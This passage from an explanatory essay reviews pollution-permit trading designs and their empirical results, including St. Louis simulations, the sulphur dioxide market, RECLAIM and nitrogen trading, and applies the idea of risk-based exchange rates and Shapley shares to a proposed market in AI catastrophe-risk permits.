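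But sulphur dioxide from tall chimneys contributes to acid rain elsewhere. Receptor permits left almost four times as much long-range sulphate pollution as the pool did. When Atkinson also required this pollution to be halved, the cost of receptor permits rose to $113 million, while the pool already met the requirement. Much of the original saving had come from leaving distant places off the list of receptors.

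The extra cost of a single pool depends on local geography. In the simulations Tietenberg reviewed, the pool's cost ranged from 1.07 times the lowest possible cost, for sulphates in Los Angeles, to 33.9 times, for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago. The extra cost is greatest when a few large sources are close to the most polluted receptor. Where location matters less, Krupnick and colleagues think simpler trading can be worth some extra spending on pollution control.

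These figures assume that the regulator chooses the right size for the pool. To do so, it would have to predict which sources will buy the permits, which depends on costs it usually doesn't know. Tietenberg expects a cautious regulator to issue too few permits, which would raise the cost further. Even a pool of the right size can fail later if a new factory in a polluted district buys its permits from factories in cleaner ones.

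### Zones with one-for-one trading

A regulator can instead divide the region into zones and allow one-for-one trades within each zone but none between them. If all the sources in a zone had the same transfer coefficients, a trade between them would not change the pollution at any receptor. Trading is almost as simple as in a single pool because each source still needs only one kind of permit per pollutant.

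But the regulator's job is harder, because it must decide how many permits to give each zone. The cheapest way to divide them depends on every source's costs and coefficients. Krupnick and colleagues observe that a regulator with all this information would hardly need a market, since it could give each polluter the right number of permits directly. It would also have to revise the division as companies grew, closed or found cheaper ways to cut pollution.

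In a simulation of the Four Corners region of the western United States, a single zone cost three to four times as much as separate zones for each local body of air. In another simulation, one urban area had to be split into three to six zones to remove half the extra cost of a single zone. Both results, which Tietenberg reports, assume that the regulator divides the permits perfectly. When researchers tried rules of thumb that a real regulator might use, such as cutting emissions by the same percentage everywhere, all of them cost much more than the cheapest solution.

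Small zones have fewer traders, and they can still contain hot spots. Within a zone, a plant with a tall chimney may sell permits to a plant with a short one, whose soot lands nearby. Pollution also drifts from one zone to another. A variant of the zone system lets plants trade permits across zones at fixed exchange rates, but Tietenberg notes that the right rates change as the pattern of industry changes.

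### Offsets for each trade

Krupnick and colleagues propose a system in which permits are still in tonnes but do not trade one-for-one. A source that wants to emit more must get other sources to cut their emissions enough to keep every receptor within its limit. The regulator keeps a record of all current emissions and runs each proposed trade through an air-quality model. It approves any trade that would not breach a limit.

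This makes the exchange rate specific to each trade. When both towns in the example are at their limits, the rate is five to one. If removing a tonne cost the southern plant $600 instead of $200, it could pay the northern plant to remove five tonnes for $500, and both could gain.

As with receptor permits, the regulator doesn't need to know anyone's costs. Krupnick and colleagues show that, however the permits are first distributed, at least one profitable trade remains possible until the region reaches its least-cost solution. They do not prove that a set of market prices would lead traders to that solution.

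The system needs fewer trades than receptor permits do. If five sources must change their emissions, at most 10 pairs can trade, but with nine receptor markets the same pairs might need 90 trades. The regulator can also use its model to look for the most polluted place after each proposed trade, so it doesn't have to fix a list of receptors in advance.

The other system in Montgomery's paper also used permits in tonnes, but no trade could make the air worse at any receptor, even one where pollution was well below the limit. Suppose both plants in the example start at 15 tonnes, so each town's air contains 9 micrograms. Under Montgomery's rule, the southern plant would have to obtain permits for five tonnes from the northern plant for every tonne it added. Under the offset system, it could increase its emissions to 21 tonnes without any cut by the northern plant, because the southern town's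 air would not exceed the limit of 12 micrograms.

The offset system is cheaper because it lets companies pollute up to the limit where the air is cleaner than required, but this leaves the public with dirtier air. McGartland and Oates propose tightening the limits before trading begins, so that the air can never become worse than it was at the start. Tietenberg reports that in a simulation of soot and dust in the Baltimore region, this cost 70 percent more than the ordinary offset system but less than half as much as conventional regulation.

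Companies may also struggle to find the cheapest combination of trades, because they usually trade in pairs, one deal after another. An early trade can use up room under a limit that a later one would have used better. Klaassen and Førsund warn that this can reduce the savings even if traders have full information.

### The St. Louis simulation

*The Empirical Properties of Two Classes of Designs for Transferable Discharge Permit Markets* (Atkinson and Tietenberg, 1982) compared several designs using data from St. Louis, Missouri. The simulation covered the region's 27 largest sources of particulates (such as soot and dust), which produced about 80 percent of its particulate emissions. The transfer coefficients between each source and nine receptors came from a model of the local air.

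The researchers wanted to know what it would cost to reach a given air quality, and how far the air would miss the regulator's target if the regulator knew nothing about costs. For the single pool and most of the zones, they assumed the regulator would use a common rule of thumb that halving emissions also halves the pollution from those sources. The rule is exact only if every source has the same transfer coefficient. In one design with three zones, the regulator instead based each zone's total on typical existing emission rules.

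The last three columns of the table give the highest pollution at any receptor when the regulator aimed for 2, 6 or 20 micrograms per cubic metre.

| Design | Cost of reaching a given air quality | Aim: 2 | Aim: 6 | Aim: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for each receptor | Lowest | 2.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 |
| Permits for the worst receptor only | Slightly higher | 2.68 | 8.00 | 21.81 |
| Three zones, totals from existing rules | Much higher, but lowest of the zone designs | 2.61 | 8.95 | 18.45 |
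| Three zones, totals from the rule of thumb | Much higher | 1.93 | 7.54 | 21.16 |
| Six smaller zones | Highest of the zone designs | 2.88 | 7.45 | 20.02 |
| Single pool | Much higher, and above the zones under strict limits | 4.44 | 7.14 | 18.77 |

Every trading design was cheaper than emission rules without trading, but only permits for each receptor reliably met the target. Under all the other designs, the regulator would have needed a safety margin. With a single pool and a target of 2 micrograms, the worst receptor exceeded 4 micrograms. The six smaller zones cost more than the three larger ones and did not reliably prevent hot spots. When the target was 10 micrograms, the six zones produced the highest reading of any design, 13.22 micrograms.

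Permits for the worst receptor alone were almost as cheap as permits for all nine, because the emission cuts needed to meet the limit there often cleaned the air elsewhere too. At the strictest target, 1 microgram, permits for eight of the nine receptors were worth nothing. Atkinson and Tietenberg caution that new factories could later gather far from the worst receptor and create a hot spot there.

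The price of permits for each receptor could also change abruptly. At one receptor, the right to add a microgram was worth $2,606 a day when the target everywhere was 2 micrograms, but nothing when the target was 1, because the stricter target was hardest to meet at a different receptor. Such changes would make it difficult for a company to decide whether to buy expensive filters that last for many years.

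Part of the saving under both receptor designs came from allowing more total pollution. When the limits were loose, the sources could meet them while emitting at least twice as many tonnes as under the other designs. Atkinson and Tietenberg consider this acceptable for particulates, whose effects are mostly local, but not for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide that travel long distances.

They therefore suggest a compromise that sets an exchange rate for each trade. The seller would always give up at least one tonne for each tonne the buyer gains. If the buyer's transfer coefficient at the worst receptor is higher than the seller's, the exchange rate would be the buyer's coefficient divided by the seller's. In the two-plant example, the northern plant would give up five tonnes for each tonne the buyer gains, because 0.5 is five times 0.1. Trades could then not raise total emissions or worsen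 pollution at the most polluted place.

Later simulations of St. Louis tested a related rule, which forbids any trade that breaches a limit or raises total emissions. Tietenberg reports that, under two of the three initial permit distributions tested, this rule cost less than 10 percent more than using permits for each receptor. All these results come from one pollutant in one region.

### Known, proportional and separate effects

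The guarantees depend on the regulator knowing the transfer coefficients. These vary with the weather, the height of the chimney and the temperature of the gas, and Krupnick and colleagues note that a new filter can change them too. If the southern plant's coefficient in its own town were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the town would have 14 micrograms of pollution when the regulator expected 12, and the right exchange rate would be six to one instead of five to one. A monitor in the town could reveal the mistake. A regulator that treated pathways to an AI catastrophe as receptors would have no comparable measurement to check its coefficients.

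The theory also assumes that each tonne a plant emits adds the same amount of pollution at a receptor. But when AI systems share a flaw, the second system adds less to the total risk than the first.

Finally, Atkinson and Tietenberg assume no synergy between sources, meaning that one source's emissions don't change the effect of another's. Suppose instead that the two plants emit gases that react with each other. If the northern plant emits *a* tonnes and the southern plant *b*, the reaction adds 0.005*ab* micrograms in the southern town. With both plants at 20 tonnes, the town has 14 micrograms instead of 12. An extra tonne from the southern plant now adds 0.6 micrograms, and a tonne less from the northern plant removes 0.2, so the exchange rate is three to one. If the northern plant had cut its emissions to 10 tonnes, the rate would be 2.75 to one.

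A fixed exchange rate cannot account for such changes. It has the same problem when AI developers react to each other's trades, because the right rate then depends on how strongly a third developer responds.

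## Trading ratios in pollution markets and their results

Regulators have tried several of these designs. The largest sulphur dioxide market in the United States allowed one-for-one permit trading across the country. Other programmes restricted trades between places or set exchange rates, called trading ratios.

### One-for-one trading in sulphur dioxide

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to halve power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting generating units, and from 2000 it covered about 1,100 coal-fired units. Each unit received yearly permits based on how much fuel it had burned in 1985–87. Owners could trade the permits one-for-one within and between states, or save them for later years.

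The original aim was to protect soil, forests and lakes from acid rain. Researchers later found that cutting sulphur dioxide also had large health benefits, because the gas forms fine particles that shorten lives. The harm from a ton therefore depends heavily on how many people live downwind.

*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) compares what happened in 2002 with two alternatives. In the first, 761 older coal-fired units had to meet the same limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy, which kept their combined emissions unchanged. In the second, every unit in the programme emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any saved permits it used that year. The amounts are in 1995 dollars.

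| Trading compared with | Units covered | Compliance cost | Health damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform limit | 761 older coal units | $200 million lower | $170 million lower (0.18%) | 25 fewer |
| No trading | All units in the programme | Not estimated | $2.1 billion higher (1.8%) | 386 more |

One-for-one trading cost less than the uniform limit and did no more harm overall. It changed where emissions occurred, but large populations lived downwind under both rules. Compared with no trading, it moved emissions from the thinly populated West to the Midwest and East, and health damage rose by 5 to 10 percent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland.

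The first comparison leaves out many of the harmful trades. The 761 older units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002 but had received permits for only 5 million, and they covered two-thirds of the difference by buying permits. The uniform limit lets the group emit the same 7 million tons, so both sides of the comparison include the effect of those purchases. Chan and colleagues also warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million saving, because the two figures cover different sets of units.

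The estimated extra damage from trading depends on how deadly the particles are assumed to be and the dollar value placed on a life. Valuing each life at $2 million instead of $6 million reduces it from $2.1 billion to $750 million. Assuming that the particles cause more deaths raises it to $3.4 billion. Trading increased the damage in every version of the estimate.

*The social cost of trading* covers a longer period and is less favourable to the programme. It estimates that trades between 2000 and 2007 made damage $0.8 to $1.1 billion a year higher than under the initial distribution of permits, and $1.5 to $1.9 billion a year higher than under a uniform standard. The second result conflicts with Chan and colleagues' first comparison, perhaps because theirs applies the uniform limit only to the older units.

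Trade went in the harmful direction because of coal transport costs. Burning low-sulphur coal is one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions, and most of this coal comes from western mines. Eastern power stations had to pay more to transport it, so they had more reason to buy permits. They also had more people living downwind.

Trading also let owners sell permits they did not need. Newer coal units had to meet strict standards under earlier laws, and on average they emitted less than half the programme's target rate. Without trading, their owners would have had little reason to raise emissions to the permitted level. The no-trading comparison assumes that they would have used every permit, so it may understate the harm from trading. Chan and colleagues make this point about southern California, where state rules would have kept emissions below the permitted level.

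An AI regulator could repeat this mistake when it first hands out permits. Suppose A's system has a certified catastrophe probability of 0.2 percent a year, but A receives permits for 0.5 percent. A can sell the spare 0.3 percentage points without making its system safer, and the summed risk rises by 0.3 points when the buyer uses them. The total stays within the cap, but this is not a true one-for-one trade because no reduction in A's risk offsets the buyer's increase.

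### Ratios based on the damage from each ton

Economists have worked out the trading ratios that the sulphur dioxide market would have needed. Suppose an extra ton does damage *d*<sub>A</sub> when the seller emits it and *d*<sub>B</sub> when the buyer does. As with transfer coefficients, total damage stays constant if the seller cuts *d*<sub>B</sub>/*d*<sub>A</sub> tons for each extra ton the buyer emits. Muller and Mendelsohn (2007) derive this rule in *Efficient Pollution Regulations* and show that companies would then in effect trade damage instead of tons. If the regulator also sets the right cap, each company cuts emissions until the cost of removing another ton equals the damage that ton would do.

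They estimated the damage with a computer model of nearly 10,000 pollution sources in the United States. The model calculates the national damage from all emissions in 2002, then adds one ton of one pollutant at one source, leaves everything else unchanged and calculates the damage again. The difference is the damage from that ton, including any caused by particles or ozone that form later in the air. They needed about 60,000 runs to cover six pollutants at every source. In a market for AI risk, much the same calculation would estimate how much one system adds to the total risk.

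The ratios vary widely. In an article for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn write that Klamath County in rural Oregon would have to cut 2.5 tons of sulphur dioxide to offset one ton from Tyler County, Texas. It would have to cut 50 tons to offset one ton from Hudson County, New Jersey, which is just upwind of New York City. For fine particles, the most extreme ratio between a rural source and a big-city one is about 170 to one.

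Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimate that such ratios would have saved between $310 million and $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide programme. These figures predate their 2012 correction, which updated the mortality rates. In the 2009 paper, they also found that choosing a better cap and covering more sources of pollution could bring gains many times larger than those from the ratios.

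In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a comment on the 2009 paper, Fraas and Lutter (2012) object that uncertain damage estimates would encourage lobbying and lawsuits. A New Jersey plant that wanted to emit 100 more tons would need 5,000 tons of cuts in Klamath County at a ratio of 50 to one, but 4,000 at a hypothetical ratio of 40 to one. At an assumed cost of $200 per ton, persuading the regulator to use the lower ratio would save the plant $200,000. A one-for-one rule gives companies much less to argue about.

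### When cutting emissions costs more than expected

Even accurate damage-based ratios can produce a worse result than one-for-one trading if the regulator misjudges the cost of cutting emissions. Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, found this in their study of a large US programme for nitrogen oxides, gases from power stations and vehicles. Their 2013 working paper estimated that differentiated trading, in which a permit's value depends on the damage at each source, would have left society worse off than the one-for-one system the programme used. This was because cutting emissions seems to have cost more than regulators expected.

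In a hypothetical example, a ton of nitrogen oxides does $3,000 of damage if it comes from a city plant and $1,000 if it comes from a rural one. At each plant, the first cuts cost almost nothing, and each ton removed raises the cost of removing the next by $100.

With one-for-one permits, the regulator's best plan is to require 40 tons of cuts. Trading leads each plant to cut 20 tons, at which point cutting another ton would cost either plant $2,000, the average damage per ton. With a damage-based ratio of three to one, the city plant cuts 30 tons and the rural plant cuts 10. The total is still 40 tons, but these cuts avoid $100,000 of damage instead of $80,000. They also cost $50,000 instead of $40,000, because the city plant has to make some very expensive cuts.

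Now suppose all cuts cost three times what the regulator expected. The caps still force the plants to make the same cuts, although many of those cuts are no longer worth the money. Under a tax on each ton, the plants can cut less and pay more tax. The table gives the value of the avoided damage minus the cost of the cuts.

| Policy | Costs as expected | Costs three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one permits | $40,000 | −$40,000 |
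| Damage-based permits | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Tax of $2,000 a ton on both plants | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| Tax of $3,000 on the city plant and $1,000 on the rural plant | $50,000 | $16,700 |

The damage-based permits do better than uniform permits if costs are less than twice what the regulator expected, and worse if costs are higher than that. The damage-based tax does better than the uniform tax in both cases, which matches Fowlie and Muller's finding that a damage-based tax keeps its advantage when costs differ from what the regulator expected.

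This argument concerns total welfare, so it matters less to a regulator whose main aim is to limit harm. In the example, damage-based permits always avoid more damage than one-for-one permits, even when they are not worth the money. If safety work became expensive, a regulator that treats a 3 percent chance of catastrophe as the most the public should bear might reconsider that limit, but it would not abandon accurate exchange rates.

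### Ozone and ratios that change sign

Nitrogen oxides also create a problem that no fixed ratio can solve. In sunlight they react with volatile organic compounds to form ozone, which damages the lungs. But fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone already in the air. Where nitrogen oxides are plentiful and volatile organic compounds are scarce, cutting nitrogen oxides can therefore raise local ozone. Los Angeles long had more ozone at weekends than on weekdays, even though fewer lorries were on the road.

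Suppose that a city's ozone level, in parts per billion, is

40 + 1.2*n* − 0.01*n*²,

where *n* is the tons of nitrogen oxides that city plants emit each day. (The formula is invented, but it has the right general shape.) At 80 tons the ozone level is 72. Cutting emissions to 60 tons raises it to 76, and cutting them to 40 merely brings it back to 72. Only below 40 tons does the city have less ozone than it started with, and at 20 tons the level is down to 60.

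At the starting point, one extra ton from the city plant would lower the city's ozone by about 0.4 parts per billion. If each ton from a rural plant upwind raises the city's ozone by 0.2, the usual formula gives a negative exchange rate. If the city plant emitted one more ton, the rural plant could emit two more without changing the city's ozone.

Fraas and Lutter objected to Muller and Mendelsohn's ratios because the model behind them gives negative damage for nitrogen oxides from many heavily populated counties, so trades based on the model could let both the buyer and the seller emit more. Fraas and Lutter concluded that the estimates were not ready for use in regulation. In a published reply, Muller and Mendelsohn accepted that negative damage and statistical uncertainty are important design problems and discussed how to deal with them.

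A ban on negative ratios would stop the absurd trades, but it would not lead companies to the best outcome. In the example, the city needs a cut of more than 40 tons before anyone benefits, and each small cut at the beginning makes the air worse. A regulator would have to order the large cut directly or reward the whole cut at once.

A similar problem arises when criminals can substitute one AI system for another. In the earlier example of two equally capable models, withdrawing one lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, but withdrawing both lowers it by 1.1. An exchange rate based on withdrawing one model at a time would leave out most of the benefit of withdrawing both.

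### Trading zones in Los Angeles

A regulator that cannot estimate a ratio for every trade can block the trades that look most dangerous. Southern California did this in its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), which began in 1994. Hundreds of factories, refineries and power stations received tradable credits to emit nitrogen oxides or sulphur oxides, and the number of credits shrank each year.

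Sea breezes carry pollution inland from the coast, so the rules divided the region into a coastal zone and an inland zone. Inland plants could buy credits from either zone, but new or expanding plants near the coast had to buy coastal credits, which ruled out most sales from inland to the coast. All allowed trades were one-for-one.

The first years were a weak test of this rule. The programme aimed to cut nitrogen oxides by 70 percent between 1994 and 2003, but in its first two years plants received credits for roughly 40 to 60 percent more than they emitted. With this surplus, few plants had to make difficult cuts or depend on a particular seller. Emissions fell more slowly than planned.

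Researchers disagree about who benefited. The economists Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur compared plants in RECLAIM with similar Californian plants under ordinary rules. They found that emissions fell about 20 percent further on average at the RECLAIM plants, with no significant difference by the income or ethnic make-up of the surrounding neighbourhoods.

Their method did not model how the wind carries pollution. Corbett Grainger and Thanicha Ruangmas later traced where the emissions went and found larger improvements in richer areas. The people living closest to a plant may not breathe most of its pollution, so the result can depend on whom a study counts as exposed. Both studies evaluate RECLAIM as a whole, so neither shows how much harm the one-way rule prevented.

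### Limits for each state

One-for-one trading can also fail in court. In the 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered 27 eastern states and the District of Columbia. The rule would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions to 57 percent below the level allowed under the Acid Rain Program and let power stations trade permits across state lines.

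North Carolina objected that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its own harmful contribution to pollution in other states. A federal appeals court agreed in *North Carolina v. EPA* in 2008. It pointed out that power stations in Alabama could in theory buy enough permits to cover all their existing emissions, and Alabama's pollution would then continue to reach Davidson County, North Carolina, however much other states had cut. The court struck down the rule in July, but in December let it stay in force until the EPA could replace it.

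The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, combines one-for-one trading with a limit for each state. The limit is the state's emissions budget plus a margin for unusual years, originally 18 percent for the annual programmes. Permits trade one-for-one as long as the state stays within that limit. If it goes over, the companies responsible must surrender three permits for each excess ton instead of one.

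Suppose a state has a budget of 100,000 tons and emits 120,000. Its limit, including the margin, is 118,000, so the excess is 2,000 tons. Companies must surrender the usual 120,000 permits plus another 4,000, two for each excess ton. The penalty makes a hot spot expensive without requiring the regulator to calculate an exchange rate for every pair of power stations. But it does not always prevent an excess, because a company may still find it cheaper to surrender three permits than to cut a ton.

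An AI regulator could likewise allow one-for-one trades up to a limit on each pathway to catastrophe, such as biological misuse, and require extra permits beyond that limit. It would first have to decide how much excess risk it could tolerate, since surrendering extra permits at the end of the year cannot undo a catastrophe. Legal changes can also reduce the value of permits. The court ruling and the regulations that followed led to the collapse of the older sulphur dioxide market, and the permits that companies had saved lost much of their value.

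### Nitrogen trading in Long Island Sound

Connecticut has used location-based ratios since 2002 to reduce nitrogen in Long Island Sound, the stretch of sea between the state and Long Island. Nitrogen in treated sewage feeds algae, and when the algae decay they use up oxygen that fish need. The problem is worst at the western end, near New York City. A pound of nitrogen from a sewage plant far to the east does less harm there because less of it reaches the area.

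The state's Nitrogen Credit Exchange covers 79 municipal sewage plants. Regulators give each location a factor that reflects how much a pound of its nitrogen affects oxygen in the western Sound, and multiply every plant's discharge by its factor. If a western plant had a factor of 0.8 and an eastern plant one of 0.2, the eastern plant would have to remove four pounds to offset one pound from the western plant. (These two factors are invented.)

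Plants do not need to find trading partners, because each year the state buys credits from plants that discharge less than their limits and sells credits to plants that discharge more, all at one price. Nives Dolšak, in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), observes that high transaction costs should discourage trading when a pollutant's effect depends on location, but that good design can reduce the problem. Connecticut's exchange is an example, because its factors already adjust for location and each pair of plants does not have to work out its own adjustment.

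Nitrogen discharges have fallen substantially, but trading was not the only cause. The state also gave grants and loans for better treatment equipment, and the plants might have installed some of it without a market.

The exchange also had unusually favourable conditions. It deals with one substance and mainly one damaged area, and operators can measure each plant's discharge. Towns own the plants and do not compete for customers, so a sale of credits between two plants is unlikely to make a third less careful. A market in AI risk would have several pathways to catastrophe, no direct way to measure the risk, and developers that compete fiercely.

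### Ratios between different substances

Some regulators have set ratios between pollutants as well as between places. In areas of the United States with too many fine particles in the air, a company that wants to build or expand a large plant must offset its new emissions with cuts elsewhere. Because other pollutants can form fine particles after they leave the chimney, the EPA published standard ratios in 2008 that states could use to accept cuts in those pollutants instead.

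Under the EPA's standard ratios, a company could offset one ton of fine particles with 40 tons of sulphur dioxide anywhere in the country, or with 200 tons of nitrogen oxides in the East or 100 in the West. But the number of particles these gases form depends on the weather and on other gases in the local air. In 2011 the EPA stopped accepting these ratios by default and required states to justify any ratio with local evidence.

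If the right ratio in some city were 80 to one, a plant that added 10 tons of particles and paid for a 400-ton cut in sulphur dioxide, a ratio of 40 to one, would have offset only half its added pollution. A fixed ratio between, say, cyberattack risk and biological risk would be open to the same objection, because the right ratio could differ between two AI systems. It did in the example with invented figures for the share of 50-death incidents that go on to kill over a million people.

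A ratio can also give companies a bad incentive even when it is roughly right. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits by cutting their greenhouse gas emissions and sell those credits to countries or companies with emission limits. One of these gases was HFC-23, a waste product from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, in line with scientific estimates at the time.

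Destroying the gas was cheap, and at an illustrative price of €10 a credit, a factory would earn €117,000 for every tonne it burned. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while paying directly for the necessary equipment would have cost about €100 million. He also found that some producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

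This made it profitable to produce more waste gas in order to destroy it. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later studied Russian plants under a related credit scheme and found that the plants raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying it. The European Union banned the use of credits from HFC-23 projects in its carbon market starting in 2013.

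The way factories earned credits was more to blame than the 11,700-to-one ratio. Factories needed no permits to create the waste gas but received credits for destroying it. An AI regulator would create the same incentive if it awarded new permits for repairing dangerous flaws without first requiring permits for having them. A developer could release a system with a flaw it knew how to fix, fix it and sell the new permits. If the developer needed permits for the flaw from the day of release, the repair would only free permits it had already been required to obtain.

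### When one-for-one trading does little harm

Large differences in damage per ton do not by themselves make one-for-one trading harmful. When source A sells permits for *t* tons to source B, total damage changes by *t*(*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>), where *d* is the damage per ton at each source. The change can be positive or negative, and across a whole market the changes largely cancel unless permits tend to move towards places where pollution does more damage.

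Suppose emissions do $3,000 of damage a ton in a city and $1,000 in the countryside, and the two areas make 100 one-ton trades. If 50 permits move to the city and 50 move out, total damage stays the same. If 60 move in and 40 move out, damage rises by $40,000. A regulator therefore needs to know which AI developers are likely to buy as well as how much their risks differ. Even when total damage barely changes, the people around an individual buyer may be worse off.

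In the sulphur dioxide programme, permits tended to move in the harmful direction. The 386 extra deaths in a year were a serious harm, but a small number next to the roughly 21,000 deaths in 2002 that Chan and colleagues attribute to emissions the programme allowed. A tighter cap could have prevented far more deaths than better trading ratios. If regulators have limited time and political support, getting the cap right may matter more than perfecting the ratios.

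A market in AI risk could have the same harmful pattern as the sulphur dioxide market, for a different reason. In the earlier example, A and B's repair of their shared weakness freed 1.6 points of permits but lowered total risk by only 0.8 points. Suppose this repair costs $80 million, or $50 million per point of permits freed. Developer C has an unrelated weakness that adds 0.8 points of risk and also costs $80 million to repair, or $100 million per point.

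A and B therefore have more reason to make the repair and sell permits, and C has more reason to buy them. C can then leave its own weakness unrepaired and add new, independent risks. Systems with overlapping failures would supply the cheapest certified reductions, and one-for-one trading would let systems without overlapping failures use those reductions as permits.

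## Exchange rates based on each system's effect on total risk

Repairing A and B freed permits for twice as much risk as the repair removed from the total. An exchange rate can correct this mismatch if it is set by comparing how much the buyer's and seller's systems affect total risk. Pollution trading ratios based on damage follow the same principle, but the rate for AI systems is harder to find. The damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide depends mainly on where it is emitted, while an AI system's effect on total risk can depend heavily on which other systems are running.

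### The rate that keeps total risk constant

Let *m*<sub>buyer</sub> be the rise in total risk for each point of certified probability that the buyer gains, and *m*<sub>seller</sub> the fall for each point that the seller gives up. If the seller gives up *r* points for every point the buyer gains, total risk changes by *m*<sub>buyer</sub> − *r* × *m*<sub>seller</sub>. It stays constant when

*r* = *m*<sub>buyer</sub> / *m*<sub>seller</sub>.

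Reliability engineers call these effects Birnbaum importance. Politecnico di Milano's lecture slides *Importance Measures* (2025) define a component's Birnbaum importance as the change in the whole system's reliability for a small change in that component's reliability, provided that components fail independently. Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, define it equivalently as the probability that the component's state decides whether the whole system works.

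A group of AI systems resembles a chain, because the year is safe only if every system gets through it safely. One system's behaviour is decisive only if all the others are safe. With independent failures, its importance is therefore the product of the other systems' chances of a safe year. When the regulator divides the buyer's importance by the seller's, everyone else's chances cancel out, which leaves

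*r* = (1 − seller's *p*) / (1 − buyer's *p*).

If the seller's risk is 0.5 percent and the buyer's is 1 percent, the exchange rate is 1.005, close enough to treat as one-for-one. If the seller's risk is 1 percent and the buyer's is 20 percent, the rate is 1.24, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of cuts to a large and a small risk. At that rate, the seller would have to give up about 0.62 percentage points for the buyer to gain half a point.

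The exchange rate shifts slightly during a trade because both probabilities change. Trading one-for-one in the logarithmic unit introduced earlier keeps the rate correct throughout. Among the cases discussed here, the regulator can calculate the rate from the two traders' certificates alone only when failures are independent.

### Rates between systems that share a weakness

In the example where A and B share a weakness that accounts for 0.8 points of each one's 1 percent risk, B's exit lowers total risk by only 0.2 points, while a new independent system at C adds a full point. The exchange rate is therefore five to one. If B gives up its whole point, C can add 0.2 points and total risk stays at 2.2 percent, whereas a one-for-one trade would raise it to 3.0 percent.

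The five-to-one rate is an average over B's whole exit. If B stays and repairs only the fault specific to its system, its certificate and total risk both fall by 0.2 points, so the right rate is one to one. If B instead protects its system against the shared weakness while A does nothing, its certificate falls by 0.8 points but total risk does not fall, so no exchange rate would make it safe to sell those 0.8 points. The regulator would need to know which fault B had repaired as well as how far its probability had fallen.

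The rate also depends on who has already traded. Once B has left, A is the only developer with the weakness, so its exit lowers total risk by a full point and its rate with C is one to one. The two exits lower total risk by 1.2 points in either order, but the first developer to leave frees 0.2 points of permits for C and the second frees 1.0. At $30 million for each 0.1-point permit, the first would earn $60 million and the second $300 million. Each would therefore have a reason to wait for the other, although they could avoid this by leaving together and splitting the proceeds.

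A sale in the opposite direction has a rate below one. If C leaves, total risk falls by one percentage point, but each new system with the shared weakness adds only 0.2 points, so C's permits could cover five such systems. There would then be seven systems, each with a 1 percent risk. Total risk would still be 2.2 percent, but the expected number of catastrophic failures would rise from three to seven a century. If someone exploited the weakness, all seven systems would fail in the same year.

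### Dividing total risk among developers

A regulator might also want a figure for each system's share of total risk, perhaps to set an annual fee or decide how many permits each developer needs. Marginal contributions can't serve as these shares because they can add up to less than the total risk. A system's marginal contribution is the chance that it alone causes a catastrophe. The contributions of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 points, which add up to only 1.4 because none of them includes the 0.8 percent chance that A and B fail together.

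This gap matters if the regulator uses these figures to enforce a cap. Under a cap of 2.2 points, the regulator would appear to have 0.8 points left to issue. Issuing them to a new, independent system would raise total risk to 3.0 percent.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing among a group of players the full amount they produce together. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) applies his method to the risk that banks create for the financial system. For AI, the regulator would add the systems one at a time, calculate how much each increases total risk, and average each system's increase over every possible order.

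A comes before B in half the orders and adds 1.0 points. In the other half, B has already added the risk from their shared weakness, so A adds 0.2. A's Shapley share is the average, 0.6, and so is B's. C always adds 1.0, and the three shares add up to 2.2.

The regulator can calculate each system's share of total risk by splitting each possible catastrophic year equally among the systems that fail in it. A and B each get half of the 0.8 points they share, plus their own 0.2 points. This method avoids having to estimate the risk of every possible group of systems, and ten systems can form 1,023 groups.

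| Method | A | B | C | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified probability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Expected number of failures |
| Shapley share | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Chance of at least one failure |
| Marginal contribution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Chance of exactly one failure |

(The sums ignore the small chance that independent causes coincide.)

### Why Shapley shares cannot trade one-for-one

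Trading Shapley shares can raise total risk, even though the shares add up to it. If B leaves and sells its 0.6 points to C, total risk falls by 0.2 points and then rises by 0.6, which brings it from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. It would stay at 2.2 percent only if B sold just its marginal contribution of 0.2 points.

If the regulator recalculates the shares after the sale, A's rises from 0.6 to 1.0, because the shared weakness now counts only toward A's share. The shares again add up to the true total of 2.6 points, but A is 0.4 points short of permits even though its system has not changed. A could buy the missing permits from C, which would then have to lower its risk by 0.4 points. That would bring total risk back to the cap, but A would be paying to fix a problem created by B and C's trade.

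Shapley shares would better suit a regulator that wanted to recover the cost of inspections or distribute the first permits, because they treat A and B equally and assign all of the risk. They don't show where a safety improvement would reduce total risk the most.

Tarashev and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical banking systems, comparing three ways to set banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so that the whole system reaches the same level of risk. The first gives every bank the same ratio of capital to assets. The second gives every bank the same Shapley share relative to its size. The third minimises total capital, which means that an extra dollar of capital would reduce the system's risk by the same amount at any bank.

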